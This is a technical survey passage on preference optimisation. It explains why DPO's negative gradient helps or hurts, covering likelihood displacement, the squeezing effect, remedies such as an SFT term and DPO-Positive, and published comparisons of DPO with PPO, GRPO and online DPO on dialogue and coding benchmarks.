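The 3B model scored low on this test and the 7B model scored high, so model size may matter here mainly because it affects how difficult the task is. At 7B, SimPO beats DPO by 2.0 points, which is about the standard deviation between DPO runs with different random seeds at 3B. SimPO's collapse at 3B is far larger than that. A loss without a reference model can apparently fail badly where DPO and KTO lose little, even if it is slightly ahead in a more favourable setting.

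## What lowering the rejected response does

A DPO update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses does only the first. Comparing the two methods on the same stored pairs therefore gives an estimate of what lowering the rejected response adds. The estimate is rough because DPO also uses a reference model and gives more weight to pairs that the policy ranks wrongly.

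### Contrastive and supervised training on the same data

Tajwar and colleagues first made this comparison on a toy problem with a known reward. The prompt is one token from a vocabulary of 100, the response is ten such tokens, and the reward is the average of the ten tokens' scores. They tried two reward functions. One peaks among tokens that the reference policy rarely produces, and the other peaks roughly where that policy already puts most of its probability.

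Four methods used the same stored responses for training. Best-of-N and reward-weighted regression are supervised, IPO is contrastive, and the fourth is best-of-N with an extra term that lowers the probability of dispreferred responses. Comparing the fourth method with plain best-of-N is the cleanest test of this negative gradient, because the two differ only in that term. The term substantially improved best-of-N under both reward functions and brought it close to IPO.

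IPO learned a better policy than the supervised methods. When good responses were unlikely under the reference policy, IPO also had a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence, so its advantage did not come only from moving further from the reference policy. When good responses were already likely, the gap between IPO and reward-weighted regression was smaller. In a simpler version with one-token responses, best-of-N beat IPO under the second reward function.

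The next experiments used language models and rewards that depended only on response length. In the Min Length task, shorter responses earn higher rewards, and the reference model rarely writes the best ones. In Mode Length, the best response has the dataset's average length, which is common under the reference model. Skew Length uses the same reward as Min Length, but the researchers truncated 95% of the stored responses to random, usually short, lengths and left the other 5% as the SFT model wrote them. The data then contain many of the short responses that the reference model rarely produces.

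DPO produced shorter responses than reward-weighted regression and Pref-FT (SFT on the chosen responses) on Min Length and Skew Length, but all three performed similarly on Mode Length.

Tajwar and colleagues then compared DPO with Pref-FT on ordinary preference data. For AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human preferences, they sampled two responses to each prompt from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and used a gold reward model to label the preferred one. For UltraFeedback, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on pairs of responses from other models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and scored its responses with a 13-billion-parameter reward model. DPO improved the gold reward more in both cases.

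They concluded that a negative gradient helps when the best responses are unlikely under the reference model and adds little when they are already likely. They expect real preference data to fall mostly into the first case, because labellers tend to prefer responses much longer than typical ones. If so, some of DPO's advantage on real data may come from longer responses, which a reward model trained on similar labels would also favour.

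Tang and colleagues found a possible exception. Alongside IPO, they trained policies with a supervised loss that raises the probability of the winning response in each pair and ignores the loser. On stored comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots, the supervised loss did well enough that they suggested SFT on the winning responses might be sufficient for that dataset. They did not test whether the good responses in the dataset were already likely under the SFT model, so the result neither supports nor contradicts the condition that Tajwar and colleagues proposed.

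The negative gradient may also matter more at some stages of training than others. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits the DPO loss into a positive part and a negative part and examines the direction in which each moves the model. Early in training, the positive part has most of the effect and the negative part opposes it. Later, the negative part visibly influences behaviour outside the training distribution but has no clear influence within it. The paper suggests that this may help explain why DPO generalises better than SFT.

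### Mode-seeking and mode-covering objectives

To explain these results, Tajwar and colleagues distinguish two ways of moving a policy $\pi$ towards the best policy $\pi^*$. KL divergence is not symmetric, so there are two distances to minimise:

$$\text{forward: } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi^*(y)\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)},\qquad \text{reverse: } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

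The forward divergence is large if $\pi$ gives little probability to any response that is likely under $\pi^*$. Minimising it spreads probability over all the good responses, so researchers call it mode-covering. The reverse divergence is large if $\pi$ often produces responses that are unlikely under $\pi^*$. It can be fairly small even when $\pi$ concentrates on one group of good responses and rarely produces the others, so minimising it is mode-seeking.

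Their Lemma 6.3 places offline supervised methods in the mode-covering group. Such a method draws responses from the reference model, gives each a weight $F(x,y)$, and maximises

$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,F(x,y)\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Normalising $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}F$ gives a probability distribution, and maximising the expression is equivalent to minimising the forward divergence from that distribution to the policy. If $F=e^{r/\beta}$, the distribution is $\pi^*$. The lemma assumes that no weight is negative and that every prompt has at least one response with a positive weight. Lowering a response's probability would require a negative weight, so the lemma does not cover contrastive losses.

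Lemma 6.1 covers methods that sample from the current policy. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse divergence to $\pi^*$, as the derivation of DPO showed. The lemma also applies to supervised methods that keep sampling from the policy.

DPO and IPO on stored pairs minimise neither divergence, so Lemma 6.2 instead compares a gradient step that has a negative term with the same step without one. For any model, there is some dataset on which the step with the negative term widens the gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities at least as much as the step without it. The negative term also leaves the chosen response at least as likely as it would otherwise be, and the rejected one no more likely, provided that the gradients of the two log-probabilities do not point in the same direction, on average and throughout training.

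These claims are weaker than the label "mode-seeking" suggests. The first guarantees that a suitable dataset exists, but not that a particular stored dataset is suitable. The condition in the second can easily fail if the two responses are similar. Neither claim establishes where the probability taken from the rejected response goes, although Tajwar and colleagues argue that most of it goes to responses that are already the most likely.

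A small example shows how the two divergences differ during training. Suppose there are three responses and $\pi^*$ gives them 45%, 45% and 10%, while the current policy gives them 20%, 5% and 75%. The first two responses are equally good, but the first is four times as likely at present. For a policy with an independent logit (the score that the softmax function turns into a probability) for each response, Tajwar and colleagues derive how much one gradient step changes each log-probability. Leaving out the step size and a constant that is the same for every response, the changes are:

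| Response | Best policy | Current policy | Change, forward KL | Change, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | 20% | +0.25 | +0.41 |
| Second | 45% | 5% | +0.40 | +0.17 |
| Third | 10% | 75% | −0.65 | −0.58 |

The forward divergence gives the larger boost to the second response, which is further from its target. The reverse divergence favours the first, because it is already more likely. Training with either would eventually reach $\pi^*$ in this setting, since the policy can represent it exactly. But developers usually stop training well before then, and a policy that quickly concentrates probability on some of the good responses can score higher at that point than one still raising the probability of all of them.

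### Why the chosen response can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so log-ratios of −5 for the chosen response and −25 for the rejected one give the same loss as +5 and −15. The loss can therefore keep falling while the model becomes less likely to give the response people preferred.

Tang and colleagues tracked the log-probability of the winning responses in their stored pairs relative to the SFT model. It fell over time in both online and offline runs, and fell most in the offline runs. In those same offline runs, the policies' accuracy at telling the winning response from the losing one rose from chance to between 60% and 70%. The policies had learned to rank the pairs by making both responses less likely, and the losing response even less likely than the winning one. Their generated responses still improved, so a fall in the likelihood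 of winning responses does not mean that training has failed.

Tajwar and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected responses both became less likely when they trained the Pythia model on AlpacaFarm. When they trained the Mistral model on UltraFeedback, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. They attribute the difference to the larger model's capacity and to UltraFeedback's more distinct pairs, which might match a response from GPT-4 with one from GPT-3.5. The two runs also started from different models, so we can't tell from them which factor mattered most. In the toy problem, changing only the size of the dataset changed the outcome. IPO made the chosen responses more likely when there were few prompts and less likely when there were many.

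Some of the decline follows from arithmetic. If $y$ comes from the reference model, its expected log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\le 0$$

DPO does not inevitably make chosen responses less likely. In Tajwar and colleagues' Mistral run, they became more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an earlier analysis that concluded the decrease was inevitable. If chosen responses followed exactly the same distribution as the reference model's own responses, their average log-ratio would have to fall as soon as the policy changed, whatever the loss. Tajwar and colleagues point out that this condition does not hold in typical pipelines, where both responses come from the reference model and the one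 labeled better becomes the chosen response.

The general case depends on how the two halves of the update interact. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities. A DPO step on one pair moves the parameters in the direction $g_w-g_l$, so for a small step the chosen response's log-probability changes in proportion to

$$g_w\cdot(g_w-g_l)=\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l$$

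The first term is the direct effect of raising the chosen response. The second is the side effect of lowering the rejected response, which also lowers the chosen one to the extent that their gradients point the same way. If $g_w\cdot g_l$ is zero or negative, as Lemma 6.2 requires for its second claim, the chosen response becomes more likely. If $g_w\cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$, the chosen response becomes less likely even though the gap between the two responses widens.

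### Likelihood displacement and the refusal experiment

When both responses in a pair lose probability, other responses must gain it. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement, and describes it as benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Razin and colleagues showed that the decline can occur without limited model capacity, large datasets, long responses or an initial SFT stage, which earlier work had used to explain it. They trained three models with DPO. Each run used a single prompt asking whether the model agrees with a statement, and a single pair of one-word answers. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen answer's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

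| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen | Gained, similar meaning | Gained, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" | – |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | variant of "no" | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "yes" | – |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "no" | "yes", "Yeah" |
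| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The chosen response's probability fell most when Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No". This fall was harmless because the probability went to variants of "yes" that differ only in capitalisation or a leading space. But when the chosen and rejected answers had similar meanings, some of the lost probability went to answers with the opposite meaning. The same happened with IPO instead of DPO, and with models that had not gone through SFT.

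To assign probabilities to the next token, the model computes a vector from the text so far, called the hidden embedding. Each token also has a fixed-length vector, and its logit is the inner product of that vector and the hidden embedding. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding towards the chosen token's vector and away from the rejected token's. This raises the logit of every token whose vector points in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's.

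Suppose token vectors have two coordinates, one for agreement and one for being an ordinary short answer. Let the chosen answer "No" be $(-1,\,1)$, the rejected answer "Never" $(-1.5,\,-1)$, and "Yes" $(1,\,1)$. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives $(0.5,\,2)$. Adding this difference to the hidden embedding raises the logit of "No" by 1.5 and that of "Yes" by 2.5. The chosen and rejected answers both express disagreement, so the subtraction cancels most of it, and what remains favours "Yes". Repeated steps would move probability from "No" to "Yes", unless changes to the token vectors offset this.

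For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at each token of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same for the rejected one. The score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

This has the same form as the condition on gradients above, with the sign reversed, so a high score predicts that the chosen response will become less likely. The derivation treats the hidden embeddings as free parameters and sets some coefficients to one, so they tested the prediction on real models. They sorted UltraFeedback pairs by score, took five groups of 512 pairs ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained a separate model on each. The chosen responses gained probability in the lowest-scoring group and lost more probability as the scores increased. The number of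 edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the outcome.

In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer. The inner product of two hidden embeddings in current models is nearly always positive, so a long rejected response adds many positive terms to the score.

Displacement can make a model less safe when safety depends on a narrow set of responses. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, sampled two responses per unsafe prompt, and labelled refusals as preferred. In more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, so a reward model decided which was chosen. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The training was meant only to increase refusals, but lowering the probability of the rejected refusals made refusals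 in general less likely, and some of the probability went to harmful answers.

The models being trained had written these responses themselves, so sampling the pairs from the starting model does not prevent displacement. It may make displacement more likely if the model tends to give two similar answers. General instruction-following data usually seem to cause fewer problems, since DPO improves models on many benchmarks even though the probability of the chosen responses falls.

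### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes another way a negative gradient moves probability. When gradient descent lowers the log-probability of one output, it raises the logit of each other output in proportion to its own probability, so likely outputs get a large boost and unlikely ones almost none. This effect comes from the softmax function, so it appears even in a simple classifier whose outputs share no features.

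The example below has four possible outputs and a step size of 1. The step lowers D, the least likely output, in the third column and A, the most likely, in the fourth.

| Output | Before | After lowering D | After lowering A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 82.3% | 60.6% |
| B | 15% | 10.2% | 20.4% |
| C | 10% | 6.4% | 12.9% |
| D | 5% | 1.1% | 6.1% |

Lowering D frees only 3.9 percentage points of probability, but A gains 12.3 because B and C also lose probability. If B were a good response, it would have become less likely for reasons unrelated to its quality. Lowering A instead makes all three alternatives more likely.

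Ren and Sutherland proved for this kind of model that the rejected output always loses probability and that the most likely of the others always gains. The effect is stronger when the distribution is already concentrated and when the rejected output is already unlikely. Both conditions are common in offline DPO, where a person or another model often wrote the rejected response. Ren and Sutherland suggest that repeated squeezing could explain why models sometimes keep repeating the same phrases after long DPO training. Responses sampled from the current policy are more likely under it, so lowering their probability causes less squeezing.

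A full DPO step also pushes up the probability of the chosen response. Razin and colleagues proved that if both responses are single tokens and the hidden embedding cannot change, this upward push always prevents the chosen response from losing probability. In longer responses, the tokens after the first difference follow different text, so the upward and downward pushes there act on different probability distributions. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated in real language models, where the two pushes also influence each other through shared parameters.

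The squeezing effect and mode-seeking describe much the same movement of probability towards responses that are already likely. Tajwar and colleagues regard this movement as the source of the negative gradient's advantage, while Ren and Sutherland regard it as a hazard. Which view fits a given run depends on whether the most likely response is good. When the rejected response in a pair is unlikely, the loss contains no information about whether the most likely response is good.

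*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) also finds squeezing in models that take both images and text, and attributes it to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates clearly from the chosen ones. DPO gives these pairs less weight, but the weight does not reach zero, and the remaining downward push can be large compared with what the model can still learn from the pair.

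### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to add an SFT term, which makes the loss also depend on the chosen response's own probability. With weight $\lambda$, the term adds $\lambda\|g_w\|^2$ to the change in the chosen response's log-probability, which offsets the side effect of lowering the rejected one if $\lambda$ is large enough. A very large $\lambda$ would reduce the method to SFT on the chosen responses and remove most of the benefit of the negative gradient. In the refusal experiment of Razin and colleagues, adding the term to DPO prevented the drop in refusal rates.

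DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, subtracts a penalty from the margin only if the chosen response has become less likely than under the reference model. In the earlier example, a penalty weight of 5 reduces the margin for the pair with log-ratios of −5 and −25 from 20 to −5, which raises the loss from 0.127 to 0.974. The pair with log-ratios of +5 and −15, which had the same loss before the penalty, stays at 0.127.

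In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. DPO on these pairs raised refusal rates more than DPO with an SFT term did on the full dataset. Most of the discarded pairs contained two refusals or two harmful answers. Keeping up to 15% of pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell when more were kept. Such heavy filtering may be acceptable for a narrow goal like refusal, where most pairs carry little information, but it would discard too much useful data from a general dataset. Without any filtering, DPO on a separate set of human-labelled responses from various models caused no displacement.

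Another approach is to make the rejected responses more likely before DPO starts. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a pipeline called "extend", which does this by enlarging the data for the preceding training stage. The other responses then lose probability more slowly during DPO, but they may still become less likely. Tang and colleagues had already fine-tuned their starting models on both the winning and the losing responses, and the winning ones still lost probability.

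Two papers from 2026 change how training lowers the rejected response. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* describes a method that uses prior knowledge to soften the pressure on the rejected response, and reports that this markedly reduces squeezing. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* keeps the DPO loss and changes the optimiser. Its analysis finds that negative-gradient updates grow fastest in directions where the loss curves most sharply, and that this growth causes the squeezing. Sharpness-aware minimisation computes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher, which discourages movement in those directions. The paper's theory predicts that this reduces squeezing without changing the preference pairs.

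## DPO compared with reinforcement learning on a reward model

Most published comparisons of DPO and PPO are between complete training pipelines, so the source of the responses and the labeller usually change along with the loss. Two large studies from 2024 favoured PPO, but by very different margins. In one, PPO led by less than one point on average. In the other, PPO solved 22.4% of a set of programming problems and DPO solved none.

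### Dialogue: HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF

In early 2024, well-known chatbots such as ChatGPT used PPO, while the best results on academic benchmarks often came from DPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) investigated whether DPO was better or whether researchers had been running PPO badly.

The first test compared DPO, iterative DPO and PPO using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 170,000 human comparisons of assistant responses. In iterative DPO, the policy generates new responses, a learned reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. A reward model not used in training scored the results. The SFT model scored 0.532, DPO 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718.

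Iterative DPO closed about 63% of the gap between DPO and PPO without changing the loss, so on this measure most of DPO's deficit came from the stored responses and their labels. The GPT-4 comparisons were less clear. GPT-4 rated PPO's response better than DPO's on 42 of 100 prompts and worse on 30, with 28 ties. PPO beat iterative DPO on 36 prompts and lost on 28. Margins this small could arise by chance with 100 prompts. Human judges also tended to favor PPO, but they agreed with GPT-4 only about 60% of the time.

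SafeRLHF, the second dialogue dataset, labels responses for both safety and helpfulness. Xu and colleagues treated the more helpful response as preferred if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They started from a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset whose responses differ from those in SafeRLHF. In some runs, they first fine-tuned this model on SafeRLHF's safe responses. The table shows helpfulness relative to the model released with the dataset, and the percentage of responses that the official evaluation model judged safe.

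| Training | Helpfulness | Safe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | −2.62 | 41.6 |
| DPO | −4.19 | 55.4 |
| DPO after SFT on safe responses | −1.62 | 71.8 |
| Same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 2.46 | 80.8 |
| Same, also without pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | 95.8 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | −3.22 | 86.7 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | −2.96 | 99.9 |
| PPO | 1.69 | 99.5 |
| PPO after SFT on safe responses | 4.47 | 99.6 |

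The extra SFT made the stored pairs more like the policy's own responses and raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 points. Iterative DPO improved safety further, matching PPO by its second round. These safety gains fit a theorem in the same paper, which shows that DPO's loss permits policies that favour responses absent from the data. But helpfulness stayed near −3 through all four rounds of iterative DPO, and Xu and colleagues do not explain why.

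The choice of pairs accounts for part of the helpfulness gap. In their main SafeRLHF comparison, Xu and colleagues trained PPO on all the pairs but DPO only on those with one safe and one unsafe response, and DPO scored −2.86 on helpfulness. Removing pairs of two safe responses removes every label that rewards helpfulness. When PPO was trained on the same filtered data, its helpfulness fell to −8.04 and its safety rate to 94.9%, both worse than DPO's, and the model often declined to answer. With only the pairs of two unsafe responses removed, PPO was ahead of DPO on both measures, with a helpfulness score of 5.88 and a safety rate of 92.6%. The PPO runs on filtered data appear to have started from the Alpaca model without the extra SFT, so the comparison is imperfect.

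### Programming problems

The other two tests used programming problems, where test cases determine whether a program is correct. This requires no reward model, so DPO and PPO can learn from equally reliable labels.

On APPS, Xu and colleagues sampled five programs per problem from the starting model to build pairs for iterative DPO. If none of the five was correct, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen response. PPO got a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise. For three sizes of Code Llama, the table shows the percentage of introductory problems that at least one of five generated programs solved.

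| Model size | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0 | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| 13B | 33.7 | 33.0 | 36.4 |
| 34B | 38.6 | 34.2 | 44.4 |

Iterative DPO made the model worse at every size. PPO helped the two larger models but not the smallest, a weaker result than the paper's summary that PPO surpassed other methods in all cases. The two methods also differed in more than their loss. PPO kept sampling through 16 passes over the problems, while DPO made only one pass because longer training worsened its results. Some of DPO's chosen programs also came from the dataset instead of the model.

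The gap between PPO and DPO was widest on CodeContest, a harder set of competition problems. The 34B model wrote 1,000 programs for each problem, and the problem's public tests were used to select ten to submit to the hidden tests. At least one of the ten was correct for 15.2% of problems after SFT, 22.4% after PPO, 3.2% after iterative DPO and 0% after DPO. The DPO model wrote meaningless code fragments after one pass through the training data.

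DPO's pairs on CodeContest were correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset, so the two methods differed in the source of their responses as well as in their loss. Likelihood displacement could have contributed to the collapse, because two programs for the same problem can share much of their text. Squeezing could have contributed too, because programs that the policy did not generate are often unlikely under it. Xu and colleagues did not measure either effect. The failure of iterative DPO is harder to attribute to stored responses. It shows that plain DPO can do damage even with nearly perfect labels, although Xu and colleagues did not test remedies such as adding an SFT term.

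DPO also depended more on where training started. With a 13B model on APPS, using the pretrained model as the reference instead of the SFT model cut DPO's average score from 12.8% to 0.24% and PPO's from 15.1% to 13.8%.

### Tuning PPO and tuning DPO

PPO did not start out ahead on APPS. Xu and colleagues began with a basic version that used batches of 64 responses, then added three changes one at a time. The table shows the 34B model's results at each of the three APPS difficulty levels.

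| Training | Introductory (%) | Interview (%) | Competition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Basic PPO | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| + normalised advantages | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| + larger batches | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| + moving reference model | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

An advantage measures how much better an outcome was than the value function predicted. Normalising rescales the advantages in each batch to a common average and spread, which keeps a few extreme rewards from dominating an update. Larger batches make each update less noisy. The third change slowly updates the reference model as a moving average of the policy's parameters, so the KL penalty ties the policy less closely to the SFT model.

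Basic PPO scored 18.0% on introductory problems, compared with 34.2% for iterative DPO, so a study that tested only the basic version could have reported the opposite conclusion about the two methods. On HH-RLHF, the same three changes raised PPO's score only from 0.706 to 0.718, and even the basic version beat DPO.

Xu and colleagues tuned DPO less thoroughly. They tried several batch sizes and values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.2, but describe only one learning rate. Performance barely changed over that range of $\beta$. However, Gorbatovski and colleagues later found that a far smaller $\beta$, 0.003, worked best for DPO in one of their settings. A smaller value might also have improved DPO's results here, though the optimum depends on the task.

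### The effect of the algorithm beside the effect of the data

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, measured how much each part of the pipeline matters for a general-purpose assistant. They started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, and evaluated it on 11 benchmarks covering factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

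Ivison and colleagues first trained the model with DPO on 14 preference datasets. The SFT model averaged 56.8. After DPO, the average ranged from 51.5 with conversations from Chatbot Arena in 2024 to 61.0 with UltraFeedback, so a poor choice of data could leave the model worse than it was before DPO. Within UltraFeedback, the strength of the models that wrote the responses mattered little, which led them to suggest that the quality of the labels matters more.

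They then compared DPO and PPO on five of the datasets. DPO trained on the same pairs as PPO's reward model, and both policies trained on the same prompts. The two methods still differed in sampling and labeller as well as in loss. The last three columns of the table give PPO's score minus DPO's in individual categories.

| Dataset | DPO average | PPO average | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
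| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 |

PPO's average score was higher than DPO's on every dataset, by 0.7 points overall, a difference that Ivison and colleagues found statistically significant. PPO scored higher on coding on all five datasets but lower on truthfulness on four of them. Its average advantage of 2.3 points on safety comes almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where DPO had made the model much less safe. PPO-trained models were also far more likely to reason step by step on maths problems, which may explain part of their advantage in reasoning.

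PPO's lead of 0.7 points is small compared with the 6.3-point gap between DPO's best and worst results on these five datasets. It is also close to the variation between runs. The paper reports an average of 62.2 for PPO on UltraFeedback in its main comparison and 61.7 for the same set-up in another experiment. The consistency of PPO's lead across datasets is better evidence of its advantage than the size of the lead on any one dataset.

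Improving the reward model had a modest effect on PPO. When Ivison and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from the SFT model, the 13B reward model raised the average on a subset of the benchmarks by 5.8 points and a 70B one raised it by 10.3. But with PPO, switching to the larger reward model raised the PPO-trained model's average only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, went from 53% to 58%.

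PPO does not need labelled prompts, so developers can choose prompts to suit a task. With prompts from the GSM8K training set and a 70B reward model, accuracy on GSM8K reached 62%, compared with 46% after SFT. But adding maths and coding prompts to the general mix lowered the overall average by 0.3 to 0.7 points.

The same order held for a newer 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which averaged 64.1 with DPO, 64.9 with PPO and an 8B reward model, and 65.8 with PPO and a 70B reward model. The last result also reflects the use of a reward model much larger than the policy. Offline DPO can use such a model only if someone relabels the stored pairs with it.

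The two 2024 studies got opposite results from larger PPO batches, so tuning advice from one does not carry over neatly to the other. When Ivison and colleagues raised the number of prompts per batch from 64 to 512, the average score fell by 0.6 points. Each larger batch supplied eight successive updates, so the later updates used slightly outdated responses. Xu and colleagues split 512 responses into only four groups and saw large gains over batches of 64.

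### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

A blog post from April 2025, *Challenges of Sample Inefficiency (CSI)*, compares the two methods on programming problems from the LeetCode website. Its training pairs came from responses by GPT-4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and other models to 1,200 problems, and LeetCode's checks determined which responses were correct. The SFT model scored 21.2% on a test set of 474 later problems. The table shows the change from that score, in percentage points, after training on different shares of the pairs.

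| Method | 20% of pairs | 40% | 60% | 80% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.2 | +1.6 | +1.4 | +0.3 | −1.4 |
| PPO | +1.4 | +2.0 | +3.0 | +3.9 | +4.6 |

The post attributes DPO's results to sample inefficiency, meaning that DPO needs more data than PPO to learn the same thing. But if inefficiency were the only problem, DPO would have improved slowly as the data grew, and instead it got worse after the 40% mark. Harm from long training on other models' responses would better explain the decline. The post is weak evidence on its own, because it gives no error bars, model size or tuning details, and the early differences are only a few problems.

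Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, came closer to isolating the effect of the loss. They trained an 8B Llama 3.1 model with offline DPO, online DPO and GRPO. Online DPO generates new responses at every step. GRPO, a variant of PPO, compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt, so it needs no value function. All the methods used the same reward model to judge responses to ordinary user requests.

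| Training | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 judge (%) | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Online DPO beat GRPO in three of the four combinations of benchmark and judge, all except the Arena-Hard result in the table. The two methods performed similarly on maths problems with checkable answers. Offline DPO was well behind both in every case. Online DPO and GRPO both use responses from the current policy and the same labeller, so they differ only in the loss and how it uses the responses. DPO trained only on the best and worst response to each prompt, while GRPO used all of them.

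The result conflicts with the view that a contrastive loss is inherently worse than a reinforcement learning objective, at least for this model and these tasks. It doesn't overturn the CodeContest failure, since Lanchantin and colleagues did not train on programming problems and started from a model that already followed instructions well. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) also suggests that the gap comes from the training data rather than the loss. It changes only the data, keeping the DPO loss and all hyperparameters fixed, and finds that online training beats offline training.

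DPO should outperform RLHF under some conditions. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) analyses cases where the reward model or the policy cannot represent its target. If the reward model cannot represent people's true preferences, DPO can do better because it trains the policy directly on the labels. If the policy is limited instead, RLHF has the advantage. With neither limitation, the two methods should reach equally good policies. In practice, developers rarely know which limitation is larger.

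### Whether DPO is enough when cost counts

The comparisons with offline DPO can show which pipeline worked better in a given setting, but not that the loss alone caused the difference. *DDO-RM* (2026), which proposes another method based on a reward model, acknowledges this problem in its own benchmark against DPO. It recommends a comparison with PPO that uses the same reward model, prompts, and budget for generating responses.

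A developer with limited resources may still be right to compare the pipelines. Ivison and colleagues needed 9 hours to train a 13B model with DPO on about 60,000 pairs. PPO took three days, plus about 10 hours for the reward model, or roughly nine times as long. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) puts PPO's training cost at four to eight times DPO's. These figures exclude tuning, which makes PPO even more expensive if it takes several runs to find settings that work.

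*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes DPO as the most widely adopted method for preference training because it is simple and efficient. Cost matters more for agents that carry out long research tasks, since each new response can involve many steps. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains such agents with offline DPO to avoid the expense of online reinforcement learning. It draws its preference pairs from the SFT model, which avoids the mismatch between data and model that hurt DPO on SafeRLHF.

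The case for DPO is strongest for general assistants with good preference data. Ivison and colleagues found that switching from DPO to PPO improved scores by 0.1 to 1.2 points, while switching the DPO dataset from HH-RLHF to UltraFeedback improved them by 3.2. With the compute needed for one PPO run, a developer could try DPO on several datasets and keep the best result.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* goes further and cites the same experiments as evidence that DPO can match PPO when the preference data are good, but the results do not support that. On UltraFeedback, the best of the datasets, PPO led by 1.2 points, as large a lead as on any other dataset. DPO trained on good data did beat PPO trained on worse data, but PPO also improved with the good data.

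Saving compute during training doesn't help if the resulting model is unusable. After offline DPO, nearly half of the model's responses were unsafe in the first SafeRLHF run, and in the CodeContest experiment the model lost its ability to solve the problems. In both cases, the stored responses differed from what the model would have written. A developer can check for this before training by measuring how likely the starting model is to produce the stored responses.

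Online DPO loses much of offline DPO's speed advantage over PPO because it also has to generate responses during training. In experiments by Ivison and colleagues, generating responses took more than 95% of PPO's training time.

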